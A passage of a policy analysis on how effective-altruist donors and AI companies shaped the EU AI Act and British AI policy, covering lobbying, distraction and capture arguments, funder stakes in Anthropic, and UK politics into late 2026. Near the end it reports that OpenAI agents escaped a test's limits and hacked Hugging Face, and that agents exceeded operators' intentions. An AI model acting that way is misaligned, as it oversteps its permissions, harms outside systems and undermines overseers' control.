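Two young companies had pressed for this position. Mistral AI, a French developer founded that spring, raised €105 million four weeks after it started. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department in charge of the AI Act. President Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard a state announcement based on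 it the next.

Mistral's best-connected lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. He had said as minister that "we need more regulation" of AI, even if Europe ended up with different rules from America. When he was advising Mistral, he wrote that the planned rules would in effect ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

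Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. It reports criticism from French senators but no ruling that O broke the restrictions. O also had an official route to ministers through the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, where he sat with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta.

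In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at a cabinet retreat in August. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the law should regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. The German government adopted this argument.

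The evidence of influence is stronger for these companies than for FLI. They had documented access to the people who decided national policy, and governments then took positions close to theirs. France seems to have changed its position, since it had proposed requirements for general-purpose systems in 2022. But it held the Council presidency then, and the presidency has to seek a compromise among all the governments, so the proposal may not have reflected France's own view.

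Ministers also had their own reasons. In April 2023, two months before the first of the 12 meetings, an internal memo in Germany's economy ministry recommended that the ministry make itself "visible" on AI. Habeck said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home. Governments that wanted a national rival to OpenAI would have listened to Mistral and Aleph Alpha even if the companies' lobbying had been ineffective.

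American companies also benefited from the argument. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the law thought Microsoft and Google had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a €15 million investment. Green MEPs asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The partnership makes that a fair question, but an investment made after the negotiations does not prove that the companies coordinated during them.

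### The December agreement

Negotiators reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks. They kept binding rules but divided developers into two groups. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of any model with systemic risk must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against cyber-attacks.

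The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Engineers usually estimate this total by multiplying the model's parameters (the values it learns) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, then by six. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it if other evidence shows systemic risk.

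The five recommendations in FLI's July paper do not include the computing-power threshold. Mazzini told Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, that negotiators had to find a dividing line very quickly and that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 "played a key role in our thinking". That order set a threshold ten times higher. Mazzini called computing power "the only somewhat clear criterion", since it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data.

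The table compares the final law with FLI's main demands.

| FLI's demand | Who else supported it | In the final Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI | ALLAI, the Greens and the Left, AI Now | Yes |
| No exemption for developers who forbid high-risk uses | AI Now | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on a model | Parliament | Yes, except for most open-source models |
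| Assessment of misuse and new risks | Parliament, for foundation models | Only for models with systemic risk |
| One set of duties for all general-purpose AI | The Council | No |
| Assessment by an outside body before sale | No other group named here | No |
| Checks on customers | Microsoft and OpenAI, in some form | No |
| A separate EU agency | Parliament | No, the AI Office is part of the Commission |

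FLI's most distinctive demands were the least successful. Its proposal for customer checks failed, although Brakel and Uuk could point out that Microsoft had proposed a version of them. Its proposal for outside assessment failed in 2022 and again in 2023. Two of the four duties that apply to every developer concern copyright, which FLI's proposed articles did not cover. Google and Microsoft had both asked negotiators to remove the requirement to disclose copyrighted training material, but it stayed in the Act.

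Corporate Europe Observatory still called the deal a major victory for large technology companies. It complained that negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights, and that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis called it "fine". But France and Germany, the home countries of Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had opposed binding rules altogether and did not get their way. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate power and tends to count compromises as corporate successes.

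The companies' resistance may also explain why the strictest duties apply only to the most powerful models. Parliament had wanted broad obligations for all foundation models, and FLI had wanted one set for all general-purpose AI. The narrower result suited people worried mainly about the most advanced systems, but it also suited Mistral, whose models were smaller, and resembled what Microsoft had requested in October. FLI's July paper argued against separate classes, which counts against the view that people afraid of extinction were behind the threshold.

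### How much credit FLI can claim

FLI's wording most closely matches the law in the definition of a general-purpose AI model. In July, Brakel and Uuk asked negotiators to drop Parliament's condition that a foundation model must learn from "broad data at scale", because a developer might train one in a simulated environment instead. They suggested covering models that could handle "a wide range of distinct (downstream) tasks". The final definition covers models capable of "a wide range of distinct tasks" and mentions large amounts of training data only as an example.

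This is consistent with FLI having improved the text. But Brakel and Uuk were editing Parliament's definition, so the shared phrases could have come from Parliament. Any technical expert could also have spotted the problem with training data. FLI's proposed definition of general-purpose systems openly combined the Council's and Parliament's wording, so matching text can mean that a lobbyist copied the legislators.

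The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes fairly modest claims about its own influence. Its staff biography, *Risto Uuk*, says Uuk "contributed to shaping" the rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Uuk's 2026 article emphasises that FLI saw the problem early, but credits ChatGPT with making it "politically impossible to ignore". Outside accounts often omit FLI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), for example, lists Macron, large technology companies and LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, as influences on the Act. Zenner's praise remains the best testimony from inside the negotiations, but it dates from 2022, before the disputes that decided the final text.

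The record clearly supports two of the four claims about influence, those about money and access. FLI's donors paid for a team in Brussels, and the team reached at least one adviser close to the drafting. The claim about adoption is partly true. The EU accepted FLI's view that developers should have duties, but rejected its proposals for outside assessment, customer checks and a single set of rules.

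The claim that the law would have been different without FLI is unproven. In its strongest form, it is probably wrong about the final chapter, because ChatGPT, Parliament and the groups behind the AI Now brief would very likely have led to some rules for developers anyway. FLI's contribution is more plausible in 2021 and 2022, when few people in Brussels paid attention to general-purpose AI. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the Council had a definition, a draft article and a year of argument to build on. Without that preparation, legislators might have finished the AI Act as it stood and dealt with these models in a separate law, which Silicon Continent argues would have been more careful. The emails and comments that governments exchanged before the Slovenian draft of November 2021 would be the best place to look for FLI's part in that preparation.

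## Does the focus on extreme risk crowd out present harms or serve the AI companies?

Critics assume that the agenda the donors paid for did damage, and they usually give one of two reasons. One is that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions (the distraction argument). The other is that it helps the leading AI companies, either by producing rules that only they can afford to follow or by making their products sound more powerful (the capture argument). The Citizens used both arguments in its attack on the Taskforce, but each needs its own evidence.

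### The distraction argument

In 2023 the journal Nature urged its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument behind that sentence has four premises:

- Governments, journalists and donors have limited time, money and attention for AI.
- Warnings about extinction take up a large share of them.
- Without the warnings, much of that share would have gone to harms that people already suffer.
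- The extra attention would have led to better protection.

Critics rarely defend their claim about what would have happened without the warnings of extreme risk, which is the hardest to prove. A minister who spends a morning on runaway AI might otherwise have spent it on biased recruitment software, or on an issue unrelated to AI, such as fishing quotas.

The most careful European version of this criticism comes from AlgorithmWatch, the German non-profit that refused to support FLI's pause letter. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because public debate then turns to how to control it rather than whether anyone should build it. They also object to how longtermists calculate.

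When future generations count, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction is worth a huge number of lives in expectation. A law that protects a million job applicants from a biased program saves no lives, so it counts for less even if the estimated cut is a thousand times too large. Loi and colleagues conclude that longtermists who reason this way will always put extinction risk ahead of present harms. They add that the probabilities are only experts' personal judgments, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials. They also suspect that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster. For example, human rights abuses might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a global threat. They admit that showing this bias exists would take more research.

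This is a strong objection to ranking policies by such sums, but there is little sign that governments do so. British ministers defended the Bletchley agenda without using them, and the national security officials who advised the Taskforce routinely plan for unlikely disasters. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, defends attention to existential risk on similar grounds. It argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, a principle that doesn't depend on there being trillions of future people.

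AlgorithmWatch's main example of direct influence is American. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. But Heinrich was already interested in AI before Katz arrived, having co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019.

The boundary between present and future risks has also moved since the paper came out. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety complained that Anthropic was telling investors that AI systems that build better AI systems were a core advantage. The danger from such systems is harder to dismiss as remote when a company is citing them to sell shares.

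### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extreme risk distract the public from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. If the warnings distracted people, those who read about catastrophe should have worried less about harms such as bias.

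In a survey experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about current harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the crowding-out argument, though a few headlines in a survey only weakly resemble years of news coverage.

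Survey respondents can also call bias and extinction equally alarming, but officials planning a two-day summit have to decide which subjects get a session. The department's only full-time frontier AI researcher in mid-2023 could not work on everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that individuals become distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

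### Attention in government

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to answer the distraction argument. It breaks the argument into premises and rejects most of them. Uuk has a stake in the result because he works on EU policy for FLI. The paper points out that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as frontier models. It also cites a 2023 analysis that found that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on the subject continued to receive funding. It concedes that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control.

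Swoboda and colleagues are least convincing when they compare the Bletchley summit with climate summits, which nobody expects to deal with habitat loss or air pollution. Governments hold climate summits under a climate treaty, whereas Sunak was free to choose his subject. His ministers' decision to leave bias, misinformation and job losses to other forums is the clearest case of distraction in the British record.

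It is less clear what the frontier agenda displaced. The Taskforce's £100 million came from industrial policy, not from work on discrimination, which the white paper had already left to existing regulators. Even if the government had not been concerned about existential risk, it might have done just as little about biased software. At the summit, however, campaigners did lose a chance to press their case to 28 countries at once.

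The crowding-out argument is even weaker in Brussels. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment dated from 2021, and the chapter on general-purpose models was added to them. Foundation models may have taken time from other issues in the December 2023 talks, which also had to settle how far police could use facial recognition. But France, Germany and Italy had caused the crisis over foundation models by opposing binding rules, for reasons other than fear of extinction.

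AlgorithmWatch, citing a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, says Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, describes donors in this field as unusually focused on technical problems over social ones. Moskovitz and Tuna's other large causes are global health and farm animals, so this money would more likely have gone to malaria prevention than to digital rights groups such as AlgorithmWatch, though critics sometimes write as if those groups would have received it.

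The money may still have crowded out other voices. If donors pay for a hundred researchers who worry about loss of control and ten who worry about welfare algorithms, a ministry looking for advice will find the first group more easily, even though nobody has cut funding for the second. British officials who relied on outsiders in 2023 were exposed to this problem. This is the most plausible form of the distraction argument, and surveys and search statistics can't test it.

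Research on AI safety is more varied than either side tends to suggest. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a blurred image that a classifier gets wrong. They searched for words like "robust" as well as "safe", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and they left out the online forums where people concerned about extinction often publish. The review is therefore weak evidence of what EA donors fund. It does support Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction could drive away researchers who care about safe systems for other reasons.

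### The capture argument

Economists say an industry has captured a regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. For extreme-risk policy to be a case of capture, the rules must burden smaller rivals more than the leading companies, the leading companies must want those rules, and the safety groups must help bring them about, knowingly or not.

If testing and paperwork cost €5 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns €5 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns €10 million. But the start-up bears this burden only if it has to comply, and most small developers fall below the 10<sup>25</sup> training operations at which the AI Act's strictest duties begin. A company like Mistral would face those duties only when it tried to match the leaders, although that is also when the leaders would most like to slow it down. Small firms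 that build on other companies' models had more to fear from an exemption for the developers of those models, as ALLAI had argued.

The table sets out where groups concerned about extreme risk and AI companies stood on the main proposals in Britain and the EU.

| Proposal | Safety groups | AI companies | Same side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: government tests before release | ARC Evals helped to develop such tests | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed, but would not hand over model weights | Mostly |
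| Britain: "responsible scaling" | ARC Evals for; Miotti of Control AI against | Anthropic for | Partly |
| Britain: a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Miotti for | It would have stopped their work on larger models | No |
| EU: binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI | FLI for | Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha against, at different stages | No |
| EU: checks on customers | FLI for | Microsoft and OpenAI for, in some form | Yes |
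| EU: special rules for only the most capable models | FLI against | Microsoft for, Google against | Partly |

Companies and campaigners agreed most in Britain, where nothing was compulsory. In Brussels, where the rules would carry fines, companies fought FLI's central demand. This fits the charge that some companies were happy to talk about extreme risk as long as the talk led to voluntary promises. The stronger charge, that the industry used frightened campaigners to get the law it wanted, seems unlikely.

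GovAI is a better example for critics than FLI because people from EA-funded groups and the leading AI companies worked together on policy proposals. Its July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and CLTR, and it discussed licences for developing the most powerful models. Licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out. However, the paper acknowledged that the industry might gain influence over regulators, and ministers did not introduce licences.

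The other version of the argument is that the warnings serve as publicity, since a company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Loi and colleagues add that such warnings cost a company nothing in the near term, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. That reasoning leaves out the chance that governments will believe the warnings and pass expensive laws, as FLI wanted the EU to do.

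Swoboda and colleagues doubt that fear brings in investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains both the growth and the fear. They also note that the tobacco and energy industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is a harder case for their argument. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the sale raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, making it the largest such sale ever. The warnings did not frighten investors away, but the sale does not show that they attracted any, since a prospectus has to list risks and investors could also see how much the company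 was earning.

American critics now disagree about whether effective altruists serve the technology industry or push to regulate it. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) accused the network of creating policies that favour Silicon Valley. By autumn 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, had accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of pushing for tougher regulation, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). A White House memo also attacked effective altruists for preferring "shrimp over families". AlgorithmWatch had written only a year earlier that longtermism and effective altruism fitted well with the Trump administration's political activity, but these attacks undermine that claim.

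### The funders' stakes in the companies

Financial ties support the capture argument better than the policy record does. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, through which its executive director, Karnofsky, gained a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money, because it hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety.

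Besides Christiano's ties to both organisations, the grant page disclosed that Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with five colleagues. eNCA reports that Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who also works there. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing the connections, but disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest.

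Three of the four donors most often named in the allegations also invested in Anthropic for themselves. According to the company's announcements, Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022, and the administrators of his bankrupt exchange later sold the shares. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was close to $1 trillion by late November 2026, so a 0.1% stake would be worth about $1 billion.

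A stake like that gives a donor a reason to want rules that suit Anthropic. Tallinn was one of FLI's directors, so his investment could have influenced its lobbying. But Brakel and Uuk asked negotiators to close the gap in Parliament's text that left Claude outside the new duties, and an institute that wanted to protect Tallinn's shares would have kept quiet about it. FLI also called for a six-month pause that would have stopped Anthropic from training a more powerful model than GPT-4.

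There is no equally clear test for GovAI and CLTR, whose proposals were closer to what the companies would accept. The funders' connection to Anthropic matters even if neither group has done anything improper. A minister who hears from a think tank about how to test Anthropic's models ought to know that two of the think tank's main funders have invested in the company.

People also move between the funders and the companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving a research job at the grantmaker to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but stressed that it expressed only personal views.

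### The charge from people who fear AI

The complaint about these ties later came from people who want stronger action against AI risk. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accused the movement of growing too close to AI companies and too open to "handing the future to AI", and wanted humanists to take the lead instead. The essay appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

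A day earlier, the Center for AI Safety had organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. According to Constantin, the Center also said Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its promises to pause unilaterally, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

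The list of signatories counts against the claim that EA money buys loyalty to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety has received money from Open Philanthropy. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead FLI, signed against a company in which their fellow director Tallinn had invested. So did Andrea Miotti of Control AI and David Krueger, who had received research grants from EA donors, according to a 2023 tally by The Citizens.

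The list of signatories also weakens the distraction argument. It includes Rumman Chowdhury, who tested AI models for social harms at the Taskforce; the head of the American Authors Guild; and Émile Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics. They could sign because the statement is about corporate power, which worries people on both sides of the dispute.

But the statement accuses a company, not a movement, and it doesn't disprove Williams's charge. Effective altruists now work at Anthropic, fund its critics and own its shares. Shultz (2026, *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*) notes that the share sale turned many employees who belong to the movement or sympathise with it into billionaires and multimillionaires. If they give to AI safety groups, as Tallinn and Moskovitz have, organisations that should judge Anthropic will depend more heavily on its share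 price.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, had answered the movement's critics ten days before Williams's essay, when the loudest attacks were coming from the American right. He told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that people sometimes misread the movement's ideas because they were "just strange enough". He said it was false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. This fairly answers the claim that the movement cares only about AI, but it does not address shareholdings or jobs at Anthropic.

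Anthropic's defence is more relevant. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which it would show that careful development can succeed commercially and other companies would have to compete on safety too. On this view, effective altruists do more good inside a leading company than outside it. The defence works only if rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards faster than competition weakens them, and Anthropic weakened them when it dropped its promise to pause.

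## What became of the charge in British politics after the summit?

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Ian Hogarth about the Taskforce, agreed with part of the critics' case. In a report on large language models, the peers concluded that the government was focusing too narrowly on high-stakes AI safety. They thought it almost certain that AI would not threaten human existence within three years, and very unlikely that it would within ten. They were more worried about nearer dangers such as cyber-attacks, disinformation and child abuse material.

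The committee also warned of regulatory capture, but mainly by companies. It feared that officials who depended on the industry for expertise might adopt its views without noticing, and that exaggerated talk of catastrophe could lead to rules that shut out open-source developers and small firms. It wanted the department to invite outside criticism of its policies and to publish more about how it handled conflicts of interest in senior AI posts. The peers had good reason to ask, since Munby had declined to publish the measures agreed with Hogarth.

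Ministers did not change policy much. Four days after the peers reported, the government responded to the white paper consultation and gave existing regulators £10 million to prepare for AI. The Taskforce, by then the AI Safety Institute, had started with £100 million. The gap supports the peers' complaint about priorities, although the regulators also had their ordinary budgets.

### From safety to security

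In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, narrowed the institute's remit and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). He told it to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and to stop working on bias and freedom of speech. For campaigners who had criticised the Bletchley agenda for neglecting present harms, this meant more work on crime but less on discrimination.

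Effective altruism is a poor explanation for this change. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and the Trump administration disliked AI policies concerned with bias. Dropping the subject did Kyle little harm in Britain and removed a possible source of conflict with Washington. However, the institute kept its work on loss of control, the part of its agenda closest to EA donors' concerns.

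The AI Security Institute's largest outside funding is for its Alignment Project, which pays for research on AI alignment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) that the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and would support 60 projects in eight countries. The table groups the funders listed in the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

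| Type of funder | Names |
|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the research agency ARIA |
| Canadian and Australian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, the Australian industry department's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic |
| Philanthropic and private funds | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

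Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund is on the list, though Moskovitz or Tallinn could still have given some money through smaller funds. The list better supports a complaint about companies. OpenAI alone provided about a fifth of the fund, and AISI tests OpenAI's models. A company that pays for safety research at the body that tests its products might hope for more lenient testing, even if it attaches no conditions.

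The sums are still too small to make AISI dependent on either group. The British government gives it about £80 million a year. OpenAI's contribution equals about 7% of one year's public funding and goes to outside researchers.

The links to effective altruism are stronger among the people involved. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of the Taskforce's American partners in 2023. The board also includes Yoshua Bengio, several university researchers and a scientist from Google DeepMind. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and advertises that some of them held senior jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. A critic could fairly say that the network of 2023 still has a place in government,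 but EA-funded researchers and former company staff are hard to separate within it.

### ControlAI's campaign

The Taskforce's advisers worked inside government, while ControlAI, the campaign group where Andrea Miotti had worked in 2023, approached members of parliament. It wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. It argues that such a system could arrive before 2030, that nobody knows how to control one, and that it could cause human extinction wherever it was built. ControlAI therefore wants countries to agree on a ban, because it thinks a British ban alone would not be enough.

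By August 2026, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, more than 125 British lawmakers supported its campaign. The four it displays most prominently come from three parties:

- Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer and former AI minister
- Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP
- Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP
- Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, has also endorsed the campaign. Its supporters hold a broader range of opinion than one would expect if the issue appealed only to a small subculture. Even if all 125 of them sat in Parliament, though, they would still make up less than a tenth of its two Houses.

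Camrose (Jonathan Berry) is the most interesting name because he was the minister who said before the Bletchley summit that the government planned no AI bill for the next session. He may have changed his mind as the technology advanced, or he may find it easier to support strict rules now that he doesn't have to write them.

The number of supporters may overstate support for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The Guardian described the campaign in December 2025 as a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, which is a much milder demand. A member who signed because the government had promised regulation and failed to deliver it would not necessarily vote for a ban.

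ControlAI partly credits its success to thousands of messages that it helped members of the public write to their representatives. It also says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, as well as the prime minister's office. Money helps with this work. A group with paid staff and a good website can generate many messages from mild public concern, and an MP may then overestimate how much voters care. But the senders are real voters, and the MP can ignore their messages.

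Anthony Aguirre of FLI has also endorsed the campaign, but that does not show who funds it. The campaign's main demand also does not suit all the donors in the earlier allegations, because a ban on superintelligence would probably wipe out much of the value of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments in Anthropic.

### Matt Clifford joins Anthropic

In September 2026 MPs took up a conflict of interest involving a company rather than a donor. Matt Clifford, who had worked on the Bletchley summit for Sunak, joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, handling its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, which gives public money to ambitious scientific research. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), he had also written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting more economic benefit from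 AI.

Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what assessment the government had made before it let Clifford keep both jobs, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal, which means keeping a person out of certain decisions. The letter does not mention effective altruism or its donors.

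Clifford decided to resign two days later and announced it on 7 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan notes that The Guardian reported he had been forced out under pressure from senior MPs. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to go, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since MPs could have put pressure on him without asking him to resign.

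The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), answered Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August. He would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and he could not use ARIA's information to help the company. McDonald allowed him to remain as chair until 6 November under stricter conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

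McDonald did not answer Onwurah's most important question, which was when a conflict would be too serious for recusal. Recusal works well for a single decision, such as whether to give Anthropic a contract, but less well for information the chair already has. If ARIA's chair reads a confidential paper about a British start-up and Anthropic later considers buying that start-up, the chair cannot forget what was in the paper. openDemocracy reports that Anthropic bought at least four start-ups in 2026, so this was a realistic worry. Nobody has shown that Clifford passed on any such information.

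The two organisations were also already connected, since both fund the Alignment Project. This shows how often the same few bodies in this field share projects, but it does not mean Clifford arranged the connection.

The affair gives some support to the suspicion of companies that The Citizens had expressed in 2023, though not to its claims about Google. Sunak had begun advising Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, so both the prime minister who announced the Bletchley summit and one of the main people who prepared it went on to work for Anthropic, whose models the government was testing. Jobs taken two or three years later cannot prove that either man favoured Anthropic in office. But officials who know such jobs exist have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and a register of donations would not reveal that incentive.

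Questions about donors continued. In the same month Byline Times, which had criticised the Taskforce's advisers in 2023, investigated the funders of a UN panel on AI, while MPs in London were asking about a British official and an American company.

### The Burnham government and frontier legislation

Onwurah's letter also asked whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough. In July several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* on 7 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

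These incidents changed the argument about distraction. In 2023 a critic could describe loss of control as a hypothetical danger promoted by donors. By autumn 2026 ministers were dealing with actual cases of it, though none came close to the extinction that some campaigners feared.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, gave Narayan a seat in cabinet but did not settle how far any rules should go. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government still struggling in October to agree on that and on which risks to address. A few days later Narayan (2026), in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and emphasised present harms, including AI-generated intimate images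 and children's use of social media.

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It still depends on their goodwill, as the Taskforce did when companies refused to hand over model weights. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, with seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members, listed this lack of power among ten gaps in the law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The table compares five of those gaps with what Burnham proposed on 30 November.

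| Gap | Burnham's proposal |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to get access to models | AISI offers to evaluate companies' models |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents | Developers should report incidents quickly |
| Power to stop dangerous development or use | People should be able to step in when AI goes wrong |
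| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Developers should keep models away from bad actors |

Burnham proposed principles for an international agreement, not a British bill. He wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". The only legislation he promised in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) was a cyber security bill covering essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had set aside £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

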